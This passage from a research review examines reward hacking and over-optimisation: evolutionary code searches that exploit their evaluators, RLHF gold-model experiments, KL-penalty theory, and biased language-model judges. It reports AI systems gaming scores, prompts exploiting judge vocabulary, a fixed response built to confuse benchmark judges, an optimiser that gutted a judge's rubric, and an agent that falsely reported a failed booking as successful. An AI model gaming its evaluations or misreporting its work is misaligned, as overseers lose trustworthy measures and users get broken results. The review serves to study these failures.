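| GPT-5.2-Codex, with database | 2.63110 | 2.63599 | 568 | 742 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | 2.62721 | 2.63586 | 101 | 110 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, with database | 2.61232 | 2.63598 | 87 | 90 |

Inspection lowered the best valid score in three of the four comparisons and never raised it, so these scores do not support the claim by Ishibashi and colleagues that inspection improved the stronger model's results. Inspection also used tokens, which left the stronger model with about a quarter fewer candidates.

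The inspector kept impossible scores from becoming the official result, but on this problem a simple upper limit would have done the same. Inspection may help more on problems where nobody knows what a plausible score looks like. The searches without the inspector were already close to the best known solution, so inspection could have improved their results only slightly.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The kind of access a model has probably matters too. They also ran GPT-5.2-Codex in OpenEvolve, where it wrote each edit in a single response and could not run the code or look through the surrounding files. Its highest score there was 2.54, so it found none of the exploits that gave impossible scores in Vesper.

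### A proxy that kept rising while performance fell

A search can exploit its scoring function without breaking any rules. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, studied programs that kept improving their scores on a small proxy without access to the evaluation code, and then tested them on a larger benchmark. The task was to find motifs, short DNA patterns that a particular protein binds to. A good motif separates stretches of DNA that bind the protein from those that do not. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen binding stretch scores higher than a randomly chosen non-binding one.

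The search scored the agents' programs on 15 synthetic proteins. Smith later tested the programs on 53 real ones, using random stretches of the human genome as the non-binding examples. The search score could exceed 1, the maximum possible AUROC, so it must have included something besides AUROC. A speed bonus appears in the evaluator's reports.

Smith built an agent that followed the scientific method, with written hypotheses, predictions and reviews of what went wrong. To find out which parts helped, he compared ten versions of it, running each ten times with a standard budget of 15 scored attempts per run. He also collected two pools of one-shot programs that the same language model wrote without any feedback. Seven of the ten versions did no better on the proxy than picking the best of 15 one-shot programs from one of these pools.

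The simplest version, which received only the problem, the evaluation interface, a baseline and its last attempt, was the clear winner on the proxy. Its best run reached 0.999, while no one-shot attempt exceeded 0.869. This lead disappeared on the 53 real proteins, where the simplest version's best program scored 0.874, compared with 0.876 for the best one-shot attempt and 0.877 for the best program from the full scientific-method agent.

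The sharpest fall came in a run called G-5, which had none of the scientific-method instructions. Its proxy score reached 1.019, the highest of the ten versions. On the real proteins, scores rose from 0.816 for an early program to 0.844 for one from the middle of the run, then fell to 0.699 for a late one, even as the proxy score kept rising.

Smith found the same pattern when he ran OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and a third evolutionary system, CodeEvolve, on the task. Programs from the middle of these searches scored around 0.85 to 0.86 on the real proteins. The final programs had proxy scores of about 1.0, but on the real proteins they scored 0.58 to 0.60 or returned no motifs.

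| Program | Proxy score | Score on 53 real proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Best one-shot attempt on the real proteins | 0.802 | 0.876 |
| Best evolved program on the real proteins | 0.836 | 0.882 |
| Late program from run G-5 | up to 1.019 | 0.699 |
| Final programs of evolutionary searches | about 1.0 | 0.58 to 0.60, or no motifs |

The score of 0.882 is probably too high, because it is the highest among several hundred programs that Smith tested on the real proteins. Two more runs with the same settings scored 0.805 and 0.702.

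The fall could come partly from overfitting to the 15 synthetic proteins and partly from differences between synthetic and real data. Smith switched to new proteins and to real data at the same time. Testing the programs on new synthetic proteins would separate the two effects. Some programs returned nothing on real data, which suggests that systematic differences matter, because a program that had only overfitted to 15 examples should still return something on new ones.

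The one-shot pools show that the failure can occur without repeated feedback. Smith drew random groups of attempts from each pool, picked the program with the highest proxy score in each group and looked up its score on the real proteins. As the groups grew, the chosen program's score on the real proteins fell in one pool, but rose and then levelled off in the other.

This decline is weak evidence of a general tendency because it depends on very few programs. Smith traces it to the program with the highest proxy score in a pool of 114, which did badly on the real proteins. If that is the only such program, it appears in about one in eight groups of 15 and more than a third of groups of 50, and it is selected from every group that includes it. Without it, the decline might disappear. The calculation is the same as in the invented example of a rare exploit in a large pool.

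A temporary data leak during the study also showed how a high-scoring program can spread without an evolutionary search. The leak let the supposedly independent one-shot agents read the study's leaderboard, and two of them submitted exact copies of G-5's winning program. Smith deleted all 36 attempts from that period and left them out of his results.

*The Little Scientist*, a single-author preprint by Smith, covers one task and one language model, GLM-4.7, so other tasks may behave differently. Smith's earlier search is a counterexample. It received feedback on 15 real proteins, and its final program scored 0.881 on them. On 117 other proteins, that program beat STREME, a standard motif-finding tool, by 0.040, about the same margin as on the full set of 132. A 15-item proxy can therefore be good enough when it uses real data and the search stops well short of the maximum score.

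### Selecting the lucky over the fit

Stronger selection can also slow an evolutionary search when nothing is exploiting the score. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella et al., 2026) shows this in a mathematical model of biological evolution. Each individual has a genotype, which is a single number for its inherited fitness, and a phenotype, which is that number plus random noise. In every generation, the K individuals with the highest phenotypes reproduce and together have N offspring. Each child inherits its parent's genotype with a small random change and gets new noise.

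The phenotype is the proxy and the genotype is the target. Selection is stronger when K, the number of individuals that reproduce, is smaller. In a population of 100,000, for example, letting ten individuals have 10,000 children each is stronger selection than letting 316 have 316 each.

Talyigás and colleagues simulated populations of different sizes, with noise from either a normal or a Laplace distribution. For a given amount of noise, stronger selection made the average genotype improve faster up to a threshold, beyond which it slowed improvement. The individual with the best genotype often has an ordinary phenotype because its noise is unremarkable. It has a good chance of reproducing if the top few hundred are selected, but if only the top ten are, they are mostly individuals with lucky noise, and the population loses its best genotype.

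In the evolutionary model, stricter selection can raise the average quality of the chosen parents and still discard the rare individuals on whom later progress depends. This is consistent with the earlier result that, with normal errors of equal spread, a larger pool never lowers the winner's expected quality, because that result covers only a single choice.

The model fits program search best when the score's error is mostly chance and each candidate is tested on fresh examples. A team in this case should keep more than a handful of parents. The model fits less well when every generation is tested on the same examples, because a child whose code resembles its parent's tends to be lucky on the same ones. It fails for exploits, which are part of the code, so offspring inherit them. In the model, too much selection only slows improvement, but an inherited exploit can reduce quality, as it did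 in the cache-policy search.

The model also replaces all parents with their offspring in every generation, so an individual with a lucky score can reproduce in only one generation. But a program archive such as OpenEvolve's keeps a program and its old score until a higher-scoring program displaces it. One lucky test can therefore make a mediocre program a favoured parent for many generations, unless the team retests it.

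## How reinforcement learning over-optimises a reward model

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, whereas best-of-n and evolutionary search choose among outputs that a model has already written. A response that was once extremely rare can therefore become the usual one. A reward model normally scores the responses, and most of what researchers know about over-optimisation in training comes from experiments on reward models.

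### From human comparisons to a trained policy

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, called the initial policy. In general, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here it consists of the model's probabilities for every possible response. The initial policy writes two responses to each of many prompts, and people mark the one they prefer. Developers then train the reward model to give each response a number R that fits these choices:

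probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If A scores one point higher than B, people should prefer A 73% of the time. If A scores three points higher, they should prefer it 95% of the time. These percentages depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them.

Next, a training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make responses with high scores more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the initial policy:

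training objective = average reward − w × KL divergence from the initial policy

where w sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from the initial policy's responses. As the policy changes, it writes text that looks less and less like those examples, and the reward model's scores become less reliable.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* uses the objective's exact solution to compare training with selection. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(R/w), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose all responses score the same except for an exploit, which appears once in a million responses and scores one point higher. Best-of-n with 100 draws would find the exploit for about one prompt in 10,000. With w = 0.05, the exact solution multiplies its odds by e^20, or about 485 million, so the exploit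 makes up 99.8% of responses.

Real training only approximates this solution, and it cannot reinforce an exploit that the policy never produces. But a long run samples many responses, and once the exploit appears, each update that rewards it makes it more likely to appear again.

### The gold-model experiment

Finding when quality starts to fall requires measuring it at many points during optimisation, which would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score counted as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised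 language models from the GPT-3 family against each proxy, both by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the initial policy has a gold score of zero, two simple formulas fit the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

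The coefficient α describes how quickly optimisation improves quality, and β describes how quickly the improvement wears off. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, not from theory, and the second probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

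The first formula also shows where quality peaks. Written out, R = αd − βd², which has a slope of α − 2βd. The slope is zero at

d = α/2β

and negative beyond that point. The gold score at the peak is α²/4β, and it returns to zero at d = α/β, twice as far from the start. Since d is a square root, this means four times the KL divergence. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, quality peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws. It would take around 200 billion draws to bring the score back to zero. In this example, a developer could easily go past the peak but would be very unlikely to end up with answers worse than the initial policy's.

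For reinforcement learning, the same method gives a peak in the gold score at d = exp(α/β − 1). The score returns to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Larger proxy models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons was no better than training for one, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion but did not over-optimise sooner, since both peaked at almost the same divergence. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

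Reinforcement learning took much more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and also much more before over-optimisation lowered it. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

### What the gold model leaves untested

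The gold model both labelled the training data and scored the results, so the experiment measures how far a proxy departs from its labeller, but not how far the labeller departs from what the developer wants. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. A gold model for chat could similarly learn people's liking for flattery.

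The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, whereas people often disagree with each other and with themselves. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers make the gold model much larger than the proxies to mimic how human preferences are too complex for any finite network to capture. A larger model is only a partial substitute for those preferences, and Gao and colleagues say their method gives a lower bound on over-optimisation. They add that it probably underestimates the problem most when the proxy is nearly as large as the gold model.

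### Why the true reward turns down

The winner's curse alone cannot explain the fall, because if errors are normal and independent of quality, a higher proxy score always goes with higher expected quality. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation that applies even if the proxy is equally accurate everywhere.

We can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The expected reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies. The frequencies that policies can achieve form a shape with flat sides, and any reward function points in a fixed direction through it. Training moves roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. As long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, this raises the true reward too. When training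 reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn and follow that side in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

Suppose an assistant can spend up to an hour on an answer, checking facts or polishing the style. Each hour of checking adds 2 points to the true reward and 1 to the proxy, while each hour of polishing adds 1 to the true reward and 2 to the proxy. Starting from no work, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to add two minutes of polishing for every minute of checking. Both rewards rise until the hour is full, with 20 minutes of checking and 40 of polishing. After that, any further polishing has to replace checking.

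| Point on the path | Checking | Polishing | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 min | 0 min | 0 | 0 |
| The hour is full | 20 min | 40 min | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Highest proxy reward | 0 min | 60 min | 2 | 1 |

Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to decide when to stop training. The developer chooses θ, the largest angle that could plausibly separate the proxy from the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its gain when moving freely in its own direction. In the example, the two rewards are 37 degrees apart and the proxy first gains 2.24 per unit, so the threshold is 1.34. The gain drops to 0.71 once the hour is full, so training stops there, with a true reward of 1.33, the highest on the path. The rule does not correct the proxy, so the result is still below the 2 that an hour of checking would have earned.

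They tested the idea in small simulated environments such as grid mazes. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The proxies were blends of two random reward functions, so this figure is weak evidence of how often real reward models fail. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of environment. The loss is large because the rule stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall, even if most would keep rising.

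The rule's guarantee also depends on θ being large enough. A developer who can sometimes measure the true reward, for instance by asking experts, can estimate the angle. Calculating the action frequencies is harder. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating them from samples of the policy's behaviour, but this may take a lot of computation and give noisy results. They did not test the method on language models.

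### Whether any proxy is safe to maximise

A developer might avoid the need for stopping rules by finding a proxy that is safe however strongly training optimises it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise its expected value while lowering the expected true reward. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot makes a definite choice to clean each room or leave it.

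This changes if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the second proxy and has a true value of 1. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the bedroom nine times out of ten, scores 0.9 on the proxy but has a true value of 1.9. The worse policy therefore scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Across all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. A later summary by one of the researchers, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, sketches a proof for policies that can remember past events:

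1. Suppose that the proxy is unhackable and that neither reward gives every policy the same value. Some policy must then be best on both measures, and another must be worst on both.
2. Mix these two by following the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Both measures rise steadily as λ goes from 0 to 1.
3. Any other policy matches one mixture on the true reward and one on the proxy. If those two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one measure and loses to it on the other, so the proxy is hackable.
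4. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, which means that both measures rank all policies alike.

The theorem is relevant to language models because they normally choose their words at random. It also holds among policies close to a given starting policy, so staying near the initial policy cannot make a proxy unhackable. Useful unhackable proxies do exist for finite sets of policies, such as a fixed list of checkpoints. But according to the summary, the usual way to construct one is to change the true reward very slightly, which is little help to a developer who doesn't know the true reward.

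The definition is very strict, because a single badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never move from one to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes this definition as less strict. On Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, over-optimisation starts at d = α/2β, but hacking in this sense starts only at α/β. Between these points, the true reward is below its peak but still higher than the initial policy's.

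### When a KL penalty fails

In the gold-model experiment, the KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance from its starting point, but not a higher gold score. The gold score depended only on that distance, so the penalty affected it in the same way as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. Some policies can then have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, with almost no improvement in quality. These policies respond normally nearly all the time, but very occasionally give a response that the reward model enormously overrates.

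Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³ for any t above 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses and average 1,500. A policy that produces them once in 100 responses raises its average reward by 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original policy. A policy that produces errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 responses gains the same 15 with a divergence of only 0.0024 nats. Exploiting more extreme errors therefore requires less divergence for the same gain. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 15 would require more than 110 nats.

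Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then expected quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

The failure theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together in ordinary training. Capping the reward would rule out the failure but can introduce other errors. For example, an agent that trades shares would have no reason to avoid losses beyond the cap.

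They then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to interpret. A search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the Llama model was extremely unlikely to write it. Using that string in 1% of responses would increase the KL divergence from the Llama model by about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

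This is fairly good evidence that a KL penalty would not fail in this way with Starling, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings. It also makes the gold-model results harder to explain, because light-tailed, independent errors should not cause a decline. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, so the features that earn undeserved reward also make responses worse. Gui and colleagues' simulations of best-of-n support the general point, since normally distributed errors caused a decline when low-quality answers had noisier scores. Kwa and colleagues also accept that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than Starling.

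A KL limit provides some protection if the errors are bounded. *Optimizing the Score* shows that if the error can vary by at most M, the average gap between proxy and true reward can grow by no more than M × √(KL/2). This bound is a tenth of M at 0.02 nats, but it reaches M at 2 nats and is no longer useful. Reinforcement learning often goes well beyond 2 nats.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

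A more direct remedy is to collect new comparisons on the changed policy's responses, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the gold score becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra rounds add βd log k, so doubling k from one round to two adds as much as doubling it from two to four.

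Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, collecting comparisons on 1,000 prompts in each, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 70 million and 160 million parameters, and a 410-million-parameter policy. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and turned negative beyond a divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences when each round restarted from the initial policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained whichever method they used.

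Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. This also gave the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first, so part of the benefit probably came from quantity. But reward models trained only on the latest comparisons also did much better than the first-round model, so fresh comparisons help even when the amount of data stays the same. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one when the models were small, but averaging helped larger models more.

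Starting each round from the initial policy was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous round's policy, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a blend of the previous round's first and last weights gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover.

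Gao and colleagues' prediction assumes that each round continues from the last and that the coefficients do not change. The failure of continued training suggests that this assumption can be badly wrong. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to falling entropy. The policy's responses had become less varied, so there was less to learn from in further training. Retraining also cannot correct errors that the labellers make in every round. This experiment could not detect such errors because the same gold model labelled all four rounds.

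### Choosing a checkpoint along a run

A developer who saves checkpoints during training can return to an earlier one after quality has fallen. The proxy score is a poor basis for choosing which one, because it usually keeps rising, so the latest checkpoints score highest. Even if the score levels off, quality may have started to fall long before.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning gives an estimate of how much gain is lost by stopping a run too early or too late. They found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d, the square root of the KL divergence, is roughly proportional to the length of the run. If x is the length of the run divided by the best length, the run achieves a share of the peak gain equal to x(1 − log x).

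| Length of run compared with the best | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|
| Half | 85% |
| The same | 100% |
| One and a half times | 89% |
| Twice | 61% |
| Three times | −30% |

Stopping at half the best length loses 15% of the gain, while running for twice that length loses 39%. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore choose an earlier checkpoint. These percentages assume that the fitted curve holds throughout the run, but Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds very close to the start.

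To find the peak, the developer needs a measure that training did not use. Wolf and colleagues evaluated the policy every 300 steps of a 6,000-step run, using 2,000 prompts held out from training. Outside an experiment there is no gold model, so human judges or an independently built evaluation would have to score the responses. Using the same reward model to score responses to new prompts would repeat its errors.

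Average scores can also hide problems among the highest-scoring responses. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. The two distributions became more similar early in training, but less similar again at high divergences in every round.

### Rewards that a program can check

On tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code with unit tests, developers can avoid learned reward models by using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rewards still leave a gap between score and goal, because they usually check the final answer and ignore how the model reached it. A valid proof and a lucky guess with invented reasoning can earn the same reward, so training may encourage guessing, fabricated reasoning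 or misuse of tools.

The results for learned reward models only partly apply to a checker that gives a reward of 0 or 1. Such a reward has no heavy tail, so the failure Kwa and colleagues describe cannot occur. The checker also does not become less accurate merely because the policy's writing style has changed. But Skalse and colleagues' theorem still applies. If a program should handle any input but is tested on only two, a program that just prints the two expected outputs gets full marks.

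Gao and colleagues' curves are a poor guide to how fast quality would fall with a checker, because their coefficients describe errors in learned reward models. The outcome with a checker depends more on whether the policy ever produces incorrect solutions that pass, and on how common these are relative to correct ones.

### Weights, selection and prompts

Developers can also optimise a system by rewriting its prompt. *Optimizing the Score* compares this with training and selection in a worked example with five possible answers. The initial model gives one bad answer half the time, and its average true reward is 0.31. One proxy overrates two rare answers, and the other overrates the common bad answer. The figures below are calculated from the example's probabilities and scores. The example represents training by the exact solution with w = 0.05, selection by best-of-n with 4,096 draws, and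 prompt revision by a formula that can shift the answers in only one of two directions, up to a fixed limit.

| Method | True reward when the proxy overrates rare answers | True reward when it overrates a common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.40, after a peak of 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.10, after a peak of 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Prompt revision | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With the first proxy, prompt revision did best because its limit kept it from concentrating on the rare answers. With the second, all three methods could already reach the flaw, and they all made the system much worse. The ranking also depends on the chosen limits. Selection peaked at eight draws, so a developer who stopped there would have done better than with either of the other methods. This example did not use a language model, so it illustrates how the location of a flaw matters but does not show which method is safest in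 practice.

A score can also be exploited through prompt changes in real systems. *Optimizing the Score* describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that passed a language-model judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

The methods also differ in their lasting effects. Selection leaves the model unchanged, so the developer can remove its effects by changing the scorer or drawing fewer answers. A revised prompt affects every later response, but people can read it and restore an earlier version. Training stores the change in the model's weights, where it is much harder to find by inspection.

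A readable prompt can still have unpredictable effects. A single new instruction may change a model's behaviour more than a page of examples, so a limit on the length of edits does not limit KL divergence. Small edits can also add up over many rounds, even if each stays within the limit. Developers who optimise prompts therefore need to review the text and also test how the system's responses change.

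## Language-model judges and public leaderboards

Developers can use a program to check a sum or run a unit test, but not to judge whether a summary is fair or a contract review found the clause that matters. They have people or another language model judge summaries and reviews like these. A language-model judge is usually a general-purpose model that follows written instructions, so unlike a reward model it needs no preference data.

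### How a verdict becomes a score

In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. A candidate's score is its win rate, the share of prompts on which it beats a fixed opponent. With a rubric, the judge marks one answer at a time against a written list of criteria. Each mark is either a number, for example from 1 to 5, or a pass or fail, and the developer averages the marks.

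A rating combines comparisons among many models, including pairs that have never met. Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, produces the best-known ratings of this kind. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain that the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength π and assumes that

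probability that A beats B = π(A) ÷ (π(A) + π(B))

The site finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale like the one in chess, where a lead of 400 points usually means odds of 10 to 1. On that scale, a model with a 20-point lead should win 53% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead should win 64%. Developers use the same formula, apart from the scale, to train reward models.

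### What selection does with a small bias

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that language-model judges favour long, fluent and confident answers, as well as their own writing, and that the order of the answers affects their judgements. Candidates' answers differ in length and style, so these biases help some candidates more than others.

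This matters more when the candidates are close in quality. Suppose a judge's stylistic bias shifts candidates' scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, independently of quality, and there is no other error. Early in a project, quality might have a standard deviation of 10 points. Quality then accounts for 100 ÷ 104, or 96%, of the winner's expected lead over the average candidate. Late in the project, when the standard deviation of quality has shrunk to 1 point and the judge's bias is unchanged, quality accounts for only 1 ÷ 5, or 20%, of the lead, and style accounts for the rest.

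Repeated selection can also build up a bias that is too small to notice in one comparison. If a more confident style adds 20 rating points, it wins 53% of comparisons between equally good answers. With 1,000 comparisons, luck typically moves the win rate by 1.6 percentage points, so a developer could easily mistake a 53% win rate for a small improvement in quality. If ten rounds of revision each add 20 points through style, the final answers will beat the originals 76% of the time without being any better.

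### Constant answers that won benchmarks

Zheng, Pang and colleagues demonstrated an extreme case in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024). They submitted one fixed response to every prompt. The response imitated the layout of the judge's instructions to confuse the judge. It had a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which already corrected for answer length, and scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

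The same kind of response scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena users. Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6% between Arena-Hard results and Chatbot Arena's human rankings. A judge's rankings of ordinary models can therefore closely match human rankings even when the judge gives a high score to an answer designed to exploit it.

The judges in that attack were versions of GPT-4, so the attack's win rates are a poor guide to how current judges would respond. Evaluators have since tried several ways to make verdicts more reliable, including new output formats, rubrics based on real outcomes and statistical corrections.

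Arena's human voters have biases too, and the site corrects for some of them statistically. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry calculation so that neither affects the ratings, but this method works only for biases that someone has noticed and can measure.

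### Six rounds of calibrating a judge

Another approach is to rewrite the judge's instructions until its scores match experts' scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running systems in which one language model rewrites prompts and a judge helps score the results. In one of these systems, a prompt raised its pass rate by using vocabulary that the judge scored highly.

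One of the judges rated code quality from 1 to 5 and was often too generous. It gave 4 for robustness to a service that steadily leaked memory, which an expert had given 1. It also gave 4 to a library that contained working passwords and silently discarded errors, and praised the error handling as defensive. Wahi made six attempts to calibrate this judge on 54 directories of code:

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
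|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score, same rubric | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi's explanation is that writing the justification first makes a judge reason before it scores, instead of defending a score it has already given. He concludes that constraining the output works better than putting advice in the rubric.

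The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. Round 6 matched only three more directories than the original rubric and five more than round 5. Even if five directories improved and none got worse, chance would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time. Average error also fell, which supports the claim, but Wahi ran each version only once. Senior engineers scored just 15 of the directories. A model tuned to agree with them supplied the other 39 reference scores, so much of the table measures agreement between two language models.

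The judge also overfitted. One prompt, tuned on 15 directories, matched the reference scores on 80% of those directories but on only 51.9% of the full set. If the full set includes those 15, the prompt matched on about 41% of the rest.

An earlier prototype had also produced a constant answer, by accident. The optimising model replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder, and the judge's replies no longer contained scores. The surrounding software recorded each missing score as a 3. Since a constant 3 was closer to the human scores than the original judge had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system chose the broken prompt.

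### Putting fixed checks above the judge

Wahi's later design takes the final decision away from the judge. When a model proposes an edit to a prompt, a program first checks it against fixed rules that limit the number of edits and examples, forbid instructions to read files or run commands, and require the prompt to still ask for the correct output format. A judge then reviews the edit but cannot approve anything the program rejected. Finally, the system applies the edit, reruns the tests and reverses the edit if the pass rate falls.

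Wahi counted 13 rejections and reversals in about 50 rounds across ten sets of tests. The judge's approval was a poor substitute for testing an edit. In six of the 13 cases, the edit passed the fixed rules and the judge approved it, but it then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%.

But the final test also depends on language models, which judge whether each answer passes in the contract-analysis tests and mark the explanations in the compliance tests. An edit that wins a judge's approval without improving the answers would raise the pass rate, and so would pass the final test. Wahi accepts that fixed rules cannot deal with some of the judge's faults, such as treating a stray semicolon as more serious than an illegal contract term. He also did not run the system without the checks for comparison, and he includes the placeholder prompt in his 13 cases even though he says elsewhere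 that only a human audit caught it.

### Rubrics built from known outcomes

Quinn and colleagues looked for a rubric that would reduce false passes, where a judge marks a failed task as a success. They argue that a false pass is usually worse than a false fail, because a false pass can put a broken agent into service, while a false fail only requires a retry.

They used τ-bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines. An agent talks to a customer and uses tools to change bookings or orders, and a program then checks the final state of the database. The judge sees the conversation and the tool results but not the program's verdict.

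To build the rubric, Quinn and colleagues started with a generic one and let GEPA, an evolutionary search system, revise it. GEPA repeatedly showed a language model the cases that the judge had got wrong, along with the true outcomes, and asked for a better rubric. The search used 85 cases for revision and 26 for choosing among the results. The final rubric had five criteria, including whether the agent had actually completed the request and obtained the customer's confirmation. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was both agent and judge. The final test used 62 new cases, of which 52 were failures:

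| Method | Successes recognised, out of 10 | Failures wrongly passed, out of 52 | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic rubric | 2 | 9 | 73% |
| Rubric built from outcomes | 2 | 6 | 77% |
| Fail every case | 0 | 0 | 84% |

The new rubric reduced false passes from nine to six and made no new errors. That is a reduction of a third, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as about half. In one of the three cases it caught, the booking tool had returned an error about the payment amount, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. Quinn and colleagues acknowledge that the gain in overall agreement is not statistically significant, since a split of three to none would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

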